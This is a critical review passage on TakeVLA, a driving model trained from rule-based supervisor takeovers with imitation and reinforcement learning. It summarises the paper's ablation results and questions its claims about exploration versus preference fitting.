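In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that preference-training methods such as TakeAD are passive because they fit the policy to recorded actions and give it no chance to find better ones. Their system, TakeVLA, adds reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the scenes where takeovers happened.

The supervisor is the same rule-based program as in TakeAD. It takes over for 2.5 seconds when the car fails to slow down for traffic, is about to crash or gets stuck. The driving model describes its intentions in words before it acts. Training first teaches it to imitate the program's driving and improved descriptions, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The last second before each takeover gets a warning description but no driving label, because the program hadn't acted yet.

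TakeVLA then replays each scene for two simulated seconds. The model tries eight responses, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The penalty at each step is the car's distance in metres from the program's path, plus 30 if the car hits something.

The published ablation adds these parts one at a time, on 220 simulated routes:

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Average time to collision |
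|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Imitation of takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| With improved descriptions | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| With warnings before takeovers | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| With exploration | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

No version in the ablation uses a preference loss, so the ablation can't support the claim that exploration is better than preference fitting. It shows only that exploration added 0.54 points to the driving score and the equivalent of one route to the success rate. There are no error bars, and a difference that small could be chance. The driving score was 87.22 with only the distance penalty and 87.28 with only the collision penalty, about the same as with no exploration.

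After three rounds, TakeVLA scored 89.72, compared with 71.39 for TakeAD. This isn't a fair test of the training methods, because TakeVLA began with a model that already scored 84.79. A fair test would be to train that same model on the same takeovers with a preference loss.

The model also explores less freely than the criticism of preference fitting implies. Suppose the program passes an obstacle on the right and the model tries a safe pass on the left, staying four metres from the program's path throughout. With Gao and colleagues' discount of 0.9, the distance penalty adds up to about 27, nearly as much as the penalty for an immediate collision lasting one step. The model can learn to avoid a crash that the program's path would have caused, but the distance penalty still strongly favours the program's side of the road.
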